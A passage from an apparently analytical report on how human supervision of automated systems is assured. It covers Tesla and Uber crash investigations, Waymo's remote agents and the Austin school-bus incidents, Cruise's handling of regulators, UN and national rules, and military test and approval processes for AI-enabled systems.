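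Knowing that a system was "engaged" during a crash is not enough to tell whether the software erred, the driver missed an error, or the driver caused one. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). The NTSB later found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, as Law360 reported in *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

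### The test-car death in Tempe

Professional supervisors can fail too. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber intended the system to drive without supervision eventually, but during testing it relied on an operator in the driver's seat to prevent crashes. The operator had three weeks of training and had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and video.

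| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly; predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency but suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
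| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The software detected the pedestrian in time but did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber also had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

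Uber suppressed emergency braking for a second because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. It relied on the operator to brake if the hazard was real, but the software did not alert her when the suppression began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Even then, the software did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if hard braking could prevent the crash, not if it could only make the crash less severe.

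Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the radars of Volvo's and Uber's systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but independent tests also suggested the system could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

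The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes.

Disciplining one operator would not have corrected the problems in how Uber managed safety. Uber could have discovered the distraction from its own recordings, but supervisors rarely reviewed them. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, a camera had recorded the operator looking down for 26.5 seconds without a break. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car. It had no corporate safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

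When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds. It also changed the software to keep a pedestrian's earlier positions after reclassifying the pedestrian. The NTSB said the changes to supervision only began to address the problem.

### Monitoring, lock-outs and names

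The usual remedy for inattention is to monitor the driver. Monitoring the hands is a weak check, since a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. A camera can follow the driver's eyes, although a driver may look at the road without paying attention to it. Some systems also require drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings to drive manually for a time.

UN Regulation 171 requires such measures in Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. The car must warn a driver who looks away for five seconds, escalate the warning if the driver does not respond, and prevent further use of the system during that trip after prolonged inattention. The regulation also forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about what the system can do.

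In the Tempe crash, the operator's last glance at her phone lasted about five seconds, so a five-second limit would have triggered a warning only when she was already looking up, a second before impact. The limit would have been more useful earlier in the trip. Her 26.5-second glance would have triggered repeated warnings, and a lock-out might have ended her use of the system before the crash.

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The car must check that the driver is available to take over. After a takeover request, the driver normally has at least ten seconds before the car begins to bring itself to a safe stop. In the lognormal example above, about one driver in 80 would need longer than that. The automatic stop protects those drivers, but it does not help if the car fails to detect that the driver must take over.

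Clearer names might also correct drivers' expectations. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency argued that the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors use words such as "assist" and "team". This is plausible, but NHTSA did not measure how much the name affects drivers' behaviour. A new name would also not stop drivers who already understand the system's limits from using their phones.

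The Autopilot crashes show that inattentive drivers can pass a weak monitoring check, but not how many crashes a better check would prevent. A manufacturer could measure this by introducing new monitoring to randomly chosen groups of cars and comparing their crashes per mile with those of cars without it.

### Does supervised automation make driving safer?

Tesla argues that Autopilot makes driving safer. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has said that an accident is 50% less likely with Autopilot on, even in the first version. Tesla also publishes crash rates for its cars with and without Autopilot. The argument deserves testing, because a system that prevents many ordinary crashes could save lives overall even if it causes some new ones. NHTSA's list of crashes cannot refute the argument because it does not include miles driven.

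Road type can produce a difference as large as the one Musk describes even if Autopilot has no effect. Suppose serious crashes happen once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If drivers do 90% of their Autopilot miles on motorways, they will have one crash every 3.1 million miles with it on. If they do 30% of their other miles there, they will have one crash every 1.3 million miles with it off. The crash rate would be 58% lower with Autopilot on, solely because of the difference in road type.

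Comparisons between Teslas and the average American car may also be skewed by the owners' age and income and by Teslas being newer. Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot avoids some of these problems. But drivers choose when to use Autopilot and may turn it off in heavy rain or confusing traffic, so the more dangerous miles are counted as manual driving.

The definition of a crash matters as much. According to NHTSA, Tesla's published rates usually count crashes in which airbags or similar protective devices deploy. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record, so comparing a rate counted this way with the rate for all police-reported crashes would make an average car seem between five and six times safer than it is.

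NHTSA also found that Tesla does not learn of every serious crash, because a car may have no mobile signal or the impact may damage its antenna. These gaps would not bias a comparison between Autopilot and manual driving if they affected both equally, but published crash rates do not show whether they do. Tesla's record is still more complete than those of competitors that wait for customers to report crashes, because its cars report them automatically. NHTSA said this did not fully explain the difference in crash reports between Tesla and its competitors, and that it did not rely on simple counts to find a defect.

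If a driver takes over two seconds before impact, the crash still belongs in the record of supervised driving, even though the car is technically under manual control. A rule that counted only crashes within five seconds of the system switching off could miss up to 12 of the 55 accidental-override crashes that NHTSA studied in detail.

A fair comparison would use the same models of car on the same roads in similar weather, and count every crash above a fixed severity, including those shortly after the driver takes over. It would also have to account for drivers' choice of when to use the system, ideally by giving randomly chosen drivers access to it. Tesla's published rates do not meet these conditions, so they do not show whether supervised automation has reduced crashes, increased them or made little difference.

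## How are driverless cars that call on remote staff assured?

A driverless taxi still depends on people who work away from the car. Remote agents respond to the car's requests for help when its software cannot interpret a scene. Incident teams handle crashes and work with the emergency services. Fleet managers decide how many cars run, which streets they use, and how many staff support them. Assurance has to cover all three groups, because a mistake by any of them can cause a car to behave dangerously.

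Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Its fleet grew from about 3,000 cars in February 2026 to 4,488 in late November, when Waymo recalled all of them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### From the car's question to its next move

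Waymo's agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. As Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the process, the car starts each exchange:

1. The car meets a scene it is unsure about. It may stop, as it did for a school bus in Austin.
2. It contacts an agent with a question and a view of the scene. At Zoox, a rival company, agents may receive sound as well as pictures.
3. The agent answers the question or suggests what the car should do.
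4. The car's software accepts or rejects the advice, and does the steering and braking itself.

Agents also help after crashes. In January 2026 a Waymo car braking from 17 mph hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

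The car controls its own driving throughout, but this gives the public only limited protection from a remote agent's mistakes. A car sends a question about whether a bus has its signals on because its own system cannot determine the answer, so it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong one. It can still avoid hitting a person it detects, but it is much less able to avoid breaking a traffic rule when the agent has wrongly told it that the rule does not apply.

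In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, including its incident team, or one for every 43 cars. Agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watch them, so their workload depends on how often requests come in and how long each takes to answer.

Waymo's median one-way network delay was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Sending the scene to the agent and the answer back therefore adds about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, if both directions are equally fast. An agent probably needs longer than that to look at the scene. But half of all messages take longer than the median, and Waymo did not publish its slowest times.

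### What seven companies disclosed

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven refused to reveal how often these staff help their cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo's published figures are compatible with agents being either mostly idle or overwhelmed, depending on how often cars request help. Its cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles each hour for every agent on duty. If each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds, agents are busy 3% of the time when cars ask once every 100 miles and 28% when they ask once every 10 miles. At one request every 3 miles, agents are busy 94% of the time, and long queues form whenever demand rises.

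The request rate would need careful interpretation even if the companies released it. Markey's office reasonably treats frequent requests as a sign that cars are less autonomous than advertised, but a company could lower the rate by programming its cars to proceed more often when uncertain. A regulator would therefore also want to know how often cars should have requested help but did not.

The companies were more open about delay, though not uniformly.

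| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Withheld | Withheld |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That finding applies most directly to Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that said its staff may drive a car remotely, at up to 10 mph. The office found no research or federal standard on how much delay is too much when staff advise a car that drives itself. Several companies said that a car that cannot reach an agent in time will bring itself to a safe state, typically by pulling over.

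Waymo was also the only company with agents overseas. They make up half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence rather than an American one. Markey's office calls this an unnecessary risk because road rules differ between countries. The concern is fair, but how often agents give wrong answers is what matters, and a licence is only a proxy for that. No company has published that rate for any location. Testing agents on American road scenes and reporting the results by site would address the concern better than a rule about licences.

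In January 2026, one of Waymo's cars drove past a school bus after following a wrong answer from remote staff. Yet all seven companies later told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

### The school buses in Austin

Investigators have documented two different failures behind the reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. A remote agent contributed to one of them.

The earlier failure was in the software. Waymo designs its cars to avoid obstructing buses, and in mid-September 2025 it widely deployed a version that changed how they predict other vehicles' intentions. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo gives this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions. Waymo updated all 3,067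 affected cars by 17 November and filed the recall in December. The report does not mention remote agents.

The second failure happened on 12 January 2026, after the update. The school-bus example of an assurance case is based on this exchange, in which an agent wrongly answered "no". NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Four other vehicles had passed the bus by the time the agent answered the car's query. The Waymo car then passed it too, followed by the car behind.

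The car was right to stop, but then committed a violation by acting on a person's wrong answer. In the terms used for human reviewers, this resembles a false override more than a missed error. The car's own check was supposed to prevent it from acting on bad advice, but failed.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. A delay of a fraction of a second probably did not cause it either, because several vehicles passed after the car stopped and before the agent answered. But the NTSB has not determined the probable cause or published what the agent could see, how long the answer took, or what else the agent was handling. The safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in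 *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

The NTSB is also investigating a passing on 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, one on 25 March. The NTSB's preliminary account links an agent's answer only to the 12 January incident. It would therefore be wrong to blame remote staff for all the incidents, or to treat the software update as a fix for their mistakes.

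The update may not have fixed the software problem. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November 2025 after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that they would obey the law.

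In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. It said that most of the incidents under review came after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). News reports still give an outdated total of 19 for Austin, which an NHTSA official quoted to Waymo in an email on 24 November 2025 (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The three incidents in January and March bring the total to at least 22, in addition to six in Atlanta.

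Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car is cited only if somebody reports it. Waymo has also said that its updated cars handle stopped school buses better than human drivers do. That is believable, given that five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, but testing it requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met, including those they handled correctly.

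### Cruise after the crash

The worst failure on record by a driverless taxi company's staff followed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

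Pulling over is a sensible default after a minor collision, because a stopped car blocks traffic and may cause another crash, but it is a terrible response when a person is under the car. No remote agent ordered the manoeuvre, and the car did not wait for one to check the scene.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with the authorities. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. In those meetings, Cruise staff relied on a video to show what had happened. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and the staff did not tell them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel attributed this to poor leadership, poor coordination and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, among other causes.

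California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

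A software update could correct the pull-over manoeuvre, but not the conduct of a company that let regulators leave a meeting without knowing what its car had done. Regulators of driverless fleets get much of their evidence from the companies themselves, so a company that withholds one fact casts doubt on the rest of its safety case. Cruise's staff had enough information, and an audit could have tested beforehand how they would handle it by staging a crash, then checking who viewed the recording, how soon, and what they told the authorities.

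### UN Regulation 185 and its companion

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles and recognises other countries' approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries that write the rules into their own law, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both take the same approach:

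- **Driving standard:** the system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver.
- **Safety case:** the manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Safety management:** the manufacturer must have an audited safety management system that covers the system's whole life.
- **Testing:** evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible.
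- **Reporting:** the manufacturer must monitor the system in use and report on its performance.

These requirements, summarised in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), cover the company as well as the car. A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, likewise notes that the rules do not prescribe a single performance metric. This approach suits a technology whose failures are hard to list in advance, but it leaves the assessor to decide what a competent and careful driver would have done and how much evidence is enough.

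The rules are specific about people inside the car. A person taking over must be "suitably engaged", which includes touching the steering wheel and looking at an area relevant to driving. According to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, the drafting group's working papers discuss which mirrors and windows count as relevant areas. One proposal for the accompanying guidance would have manufacturers test a representative range of users, not only their own engineers, and explain how they chose the number of participants. In October 2026, four countries and a European safety group proposed also requiring users to respond appropriately before the car gives up control.

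The text gives little detail on remote staff. It uses "remote" 19 times but defines only "remote termination", disabling the system from a distance (GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*). It also refers to "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and the drafters had to propose guidance explaining that both mean help with a tactical decision while the car continues to do all the driving (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). The drafting group lists remote assistance among the subjects the first version does not address.

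A determined assessor could still ask for agents' error rates and staffing levels, because the safety case has to show that the overall risk is reasonable. But manufacturers have no specific requirement to meet for remote assistance, and two assessors could reasonably ask for very different evidence. The Austin exchange is one case that no specific requirement covers.

Britain proposed a way to start filling it at the drafting group's October meeting. Its paper, among those summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, separates four kinds of remote support:

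- remote termination, which disables the system until somebody lifts the order;
- remote fleet management, in which staff observe the cars but do not drive;
- remote assistance, in which staff supply information while the car drives;
- remote driving, in which a person does the driving from elsewhere.

Britain wants to agree on definitions first, without adding requirements, and then consider rules for what a car must do when expected remote support does not arrive. The European Commission separately suggested dividing duties between the company that designs the system and the company that operates it. That division matters when a taxi operator buys its cars from one firm and hires its remote agents through another.

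Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

### British and American law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has the stronger provisions on remote operations. It requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company behind the technology must obtain authorisation and remain responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. Giving the regulator false safety information, or withholding safety information from it, can be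 a crime.

The operator licence lets a regulator set conditions on staffing, training and response times before any passenger boards. But much of the detail depends on secondary legislation, and the government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Britain therefore has a better legal structure for assuring remote staff, but no record yet of how well it works.

French rules are more explicit about the staff. According to the French transport ministry's document on remote intervention (DGITM, 2024), a remote operator must be authorised and hold a driving licence for the type of vehicle, and the rules separate operators from the supervisors who check that they follow procedure.

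In the United States, no federal standard governs remote assistance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal equipment standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears. States decide whether driverless cars may operate, which is how California could suspend Cruise. The new global regulation will not change this automatically. Each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it, but can give written notice that it will not, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

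NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving, which would remain voluntary. The update may include chapters on "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight" and on safety cases. The public can comment until July 2027.

The American approach produces evidence because cars are on the road and companies must report crashes, but it is poorly suited to detecting an agent's mistake that causes no crash. The Austin passings became known largely because the buses carried cameras and the school district complained.

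### What the crash rates measure

The best argument for Waymo's arrangement is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. Waymo has said that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes this figure without giving the miles driven, the benchmark or the margin of error.

A 2025 paper by Kusano and other Waymo researchers compares Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of January 2025. The researchers calculated the human rate from police reports and adjusted it to match the vehicle types, road types and places where Waymo operated. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Its rate of crashes with a suspected serious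 injury or a death was 85% lower, but the interval is wider, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare.

Insurance data support this finding. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo counted two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have generated about 26. If the figure of 26 is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 72% to 99%. Waymo helped to write both papers, and outsiders rely on the company for mileage figures. But the crash reports go to a federal agency, and small errors in the benchmark could not explain such large differences. On ordinary city streets, these fleets had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers.

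That result does not show that the cars meet the British or UN standard. The human benchmark includes people who are not driving competently and carefully because they are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The result also does not show how often the cars cause deaths. Even the simplest comparison with human drivers needs 275 million miles without a death, which would take about 16 months at Waymo's February pace of four million miles a week. The software and staff would change repeatedly in that time.

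The crash rates reflect the combined performance of the car, the staff and the company. They cover miles in which an agent gave good advice, an incident team kept a damaged car still, or a manager withdrew cars from a flooded street. Nobody has measured how the same cars would perform without those people, or with half as many. If a company replaces its agents or doubles the number of cars per agent, its earlier crash rates therefore describe a different team from the one now operating.

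Agents may well influence too few miles for staffing to have much effect on the overall crash rate. Suppose a fleet has 160 injury crashes in 200 million miles and wrong advice from agents contributes to 2% of them, or about three. If a new staffing contractor doubles the agents' error rate, the expected total rises to about 163. Chance alone typically moves such a total by 13 in either direction, so nobody would notice the increase.

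A stable crash rate therefore cannot show that a staffing change was harmless. The effects would also be concentrated in the scenes where cars ask for help, such as school buses, roadworks and emergencies, and many of the mistakes would cause no crash. None of the Austin passings, for instance, counts towards an injury rate. A company has to measure its agents' wrong answers directly, before and after the change.

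This will become more pressing as fleets grow. According to reports in Claims Journal, Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars. At 43 cars per agent, it would need about 467 agents on duty at all times, or nearly 2,000 people working 40-hour weeks, compared with about 300 in February 2026. Most would be new to the job, and the 56.7 million miles in the 2025 paper would not include their work.

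## How do armed forces test and approve human-machine teams?

Armed forces have to approve a human-machine team based mostly on tests and on rules about who may accept the remaining risk. They can rarely build up evidence in ordinary service, as a driverless taxi fleet can over millions of miles, because a unit may use a weapon only in training for years and then depend on it in the first hours of a war.

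### From requirement to fielding in the United States

Four documents cover most of how the US military tests and approves human-machine teams. For example, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, might want software that marks buildings as possible military targets for an officer to accept or reject.

Engineers start with the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, which sets out a generic method for identifying hazards, classifying them by severity and probability, and reducing them. The aim is to eliminate hazards where possible and otherwise minimise the risk (Department of Defense, 2012). An official with enough authority must then accept any remaining risk.

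Under this standard, an operator's presence can reduce how closely software is scrutinised. If software could cause a death and nobody could intervene, engineers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If it only supplies information for an operator's decision, and the operator does not have to act on that information to prevent an accident, engineers need to analyse only the requirements and architecture before testing. Software that marks buildings for an officer might qualify for this lighter treatment. That is reasonable if the officer catches most of its errors, but the software can qualify without anyone measuring how many the officer catches.

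Weapons must also comply with the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, reissued in January 2023. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Weapons must also perform well under realistic conditions, according to the department's summary, and senior officials review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the US government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term, so the right level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation.

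The directive does not require a human in the loop. A weapon that picks its own targets after launch can comply if the commander exercised enough judgment in launching it, although a Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets, even though an officer who accepts a wrong recommendation can cause a strike on the wrong building.

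Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can alter the output, and a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no obvious meaning. The guidebook therefore recommends involving testers from the beginning, including in planning how units will use the system. If a plan for the building software gave an officer ten seconds per mark, testers could object before anyone designed the screen around that limit.

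Operational testing puts typical users and the finished system into realistic conditions. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the most specific American rules on the human side. Every test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming, and testers must assess:

- how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for;
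- whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm;
- whether their instructions and resources are good enough.

The manual also requires test data that developers never see, and a plan for monitoring the system after fielding. It does not set a pass mark for the human-machine team, so two programmes could both follow it and accept very different detection rates.

| Document | Requirements on the human side | Status |
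|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | An official accepts the remaining risk; the operator's role affects how closely engineers examine the software | In use; AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, gives its date as 27 September 2023 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Still in force in late July 2026, with a revision due by 3 September |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Early testing of teaming and of whether users' trust matches performance | Guidance, not a binding rule; first edition February 2025 |
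| Manual 5000.101 | A teaming evaluation strategy; users' ability to predict the system and handle surprises | Took effect in December 2024; excludes generative AI |

The directive's status is the least certain of the four. President Trump ordered the revision in June, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described it as pending on 24 July. After the September deadline, the 2023 wording may have been replaced.

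Programme offices also have to find the relevant rules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* lists 20 documents that staff may need when buying software, as of November 2025. Manual 5000.101 is not among them. The paper found clear support for releasing software in stages and for general cybersecurity, but weak or absent instructions on training data, when to retrain a model, and what to do when performance drifts. Staff have to fill these gaps with their own interpretations, which differ between offices.

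### Britain's duty holders

British practice puts more weight on naming a duty holder, an officer who is personally accountable for an activity that could kill people. The officer must keep the risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, or stop the activity. In military aviation, the duty holders are, in ascending order, the local commander, a senior operating commander and the head of the service.

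This system grew out of the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in September 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and left many hazards unresolved.

The British approach separates two responsibilities. The project team and its suppliers have to show that the equipment is "safe to operate", meaning that its design and maintenance are sound within stated limits. To "operate safely", the duty holder has to provide trained people, adequate supervision and missions that stay within those limits. For the building software, the project team would answer for the error rate in haze, while the commander would answer for shift lengths, the number of marks per hour, and whether officers who reject many marks get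 into trouble.

An officer's detection rate depends on both the screen and the shift, so the project team and the commander share responsibility for it. The project team has to state its assumptions about the officer, and the commander has to confirm that they hold in the unit. If the project team tested officers who checked 20 marks an hour and the unit gives its officers 60, the equipment may still be formally "safe to operate", but nobody has evidence of how the officer and the equipment perform together at that workload.

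The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI adds rules for the technology and its users, and requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. Like American policy, British policy describes the human role in flexible terms. The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, compares the wording of Australia's allies and gives Britain's phrase as "context-appropriate human involvement", which does not specify how much time or information the person must have.

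The duty-holder model covers the organisation that keeps the team fit for use, which the four American documents treat lightly. But a commander who is accountable for a risk can accept it in good faith without knowing how many errors the officers miss. The model's designers also had accidents such as aircraft crashes in mind, so it fits a drone that falls on a village better than an officer who approves the wrong building as a target.

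### The changes of 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon released an AI strategy that made speed the priority. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the strategy's two most important changes for testing. A Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them, and the department must adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

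Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons, so the board cannot waive it. But the detailed rules on human-machine teaming in Manual 5000.101 are departmental policy, which the board can apparently waive. The 30-day target also applies to generative AI, which the manual excludes until test procedures for it mature. The February 2025 guidebook also leaves generative AI to later editions.

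The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, names assurance as one of four pillars. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls for fielded systems that are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. The memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.

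Commentators disagree about how to read the memorandum. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as requiring speed and safeguards together. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Kane and Chaudhry report that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. This supports the second reading, because the memorandum does set a monthly deadline for adoption.

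Later that month the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. In the announcement, quoted by Richard and colleagues, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 2 December set deadlines for creating it.

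### Speed and the capacity to test

Armed forces have serious reasons to want speed. An April 2026 paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, sets them out fairly. Armed forces collect more sensor data than their analysts can examine. A commander who understands a situation sooner can act before the enemy does, and an autonomous system can continue its mission when jamming cuts it off from its operators. Delay also leads to more deaths if the existing method is slower and makes more mistakes than the new one.

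Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed sooner, but argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026 it raised the number of leading AI suppliers authorised on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. It also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. A year earlier, Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office, which wrote Manual 5000.101, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size.

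Thirty days is long enough for some useful tests. Suppose testers want to show, at 95% confidence, that officers catch at least 95% of a planning assistant's errors. Under the assumptions in the earlier example of remote agents, they need about 283 planted errors and 15 officers. If one recommendation in 20 contains an error and each recommendation takes two minutes to check, each officer needs about 13 hours, or two working days, for the test.

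Repeating the test for each new model is harder. If eight suppliers each released a new model every two months, testers would have to run the test 48 times a year. That would take 1,440 officer-days for a single task, and testing ten tasks would occupy about 65 officers full time. A month of testing also could not show how closely an officer still checks the assistant after half a year of good recommendations.

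Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it when nobody knows where it fails. To show that models are unreliable, they cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so those figures are weak evidence about current models. The argument holds without them, because a new model can fail on different tasks from its predecessor even if it fails less often overall.

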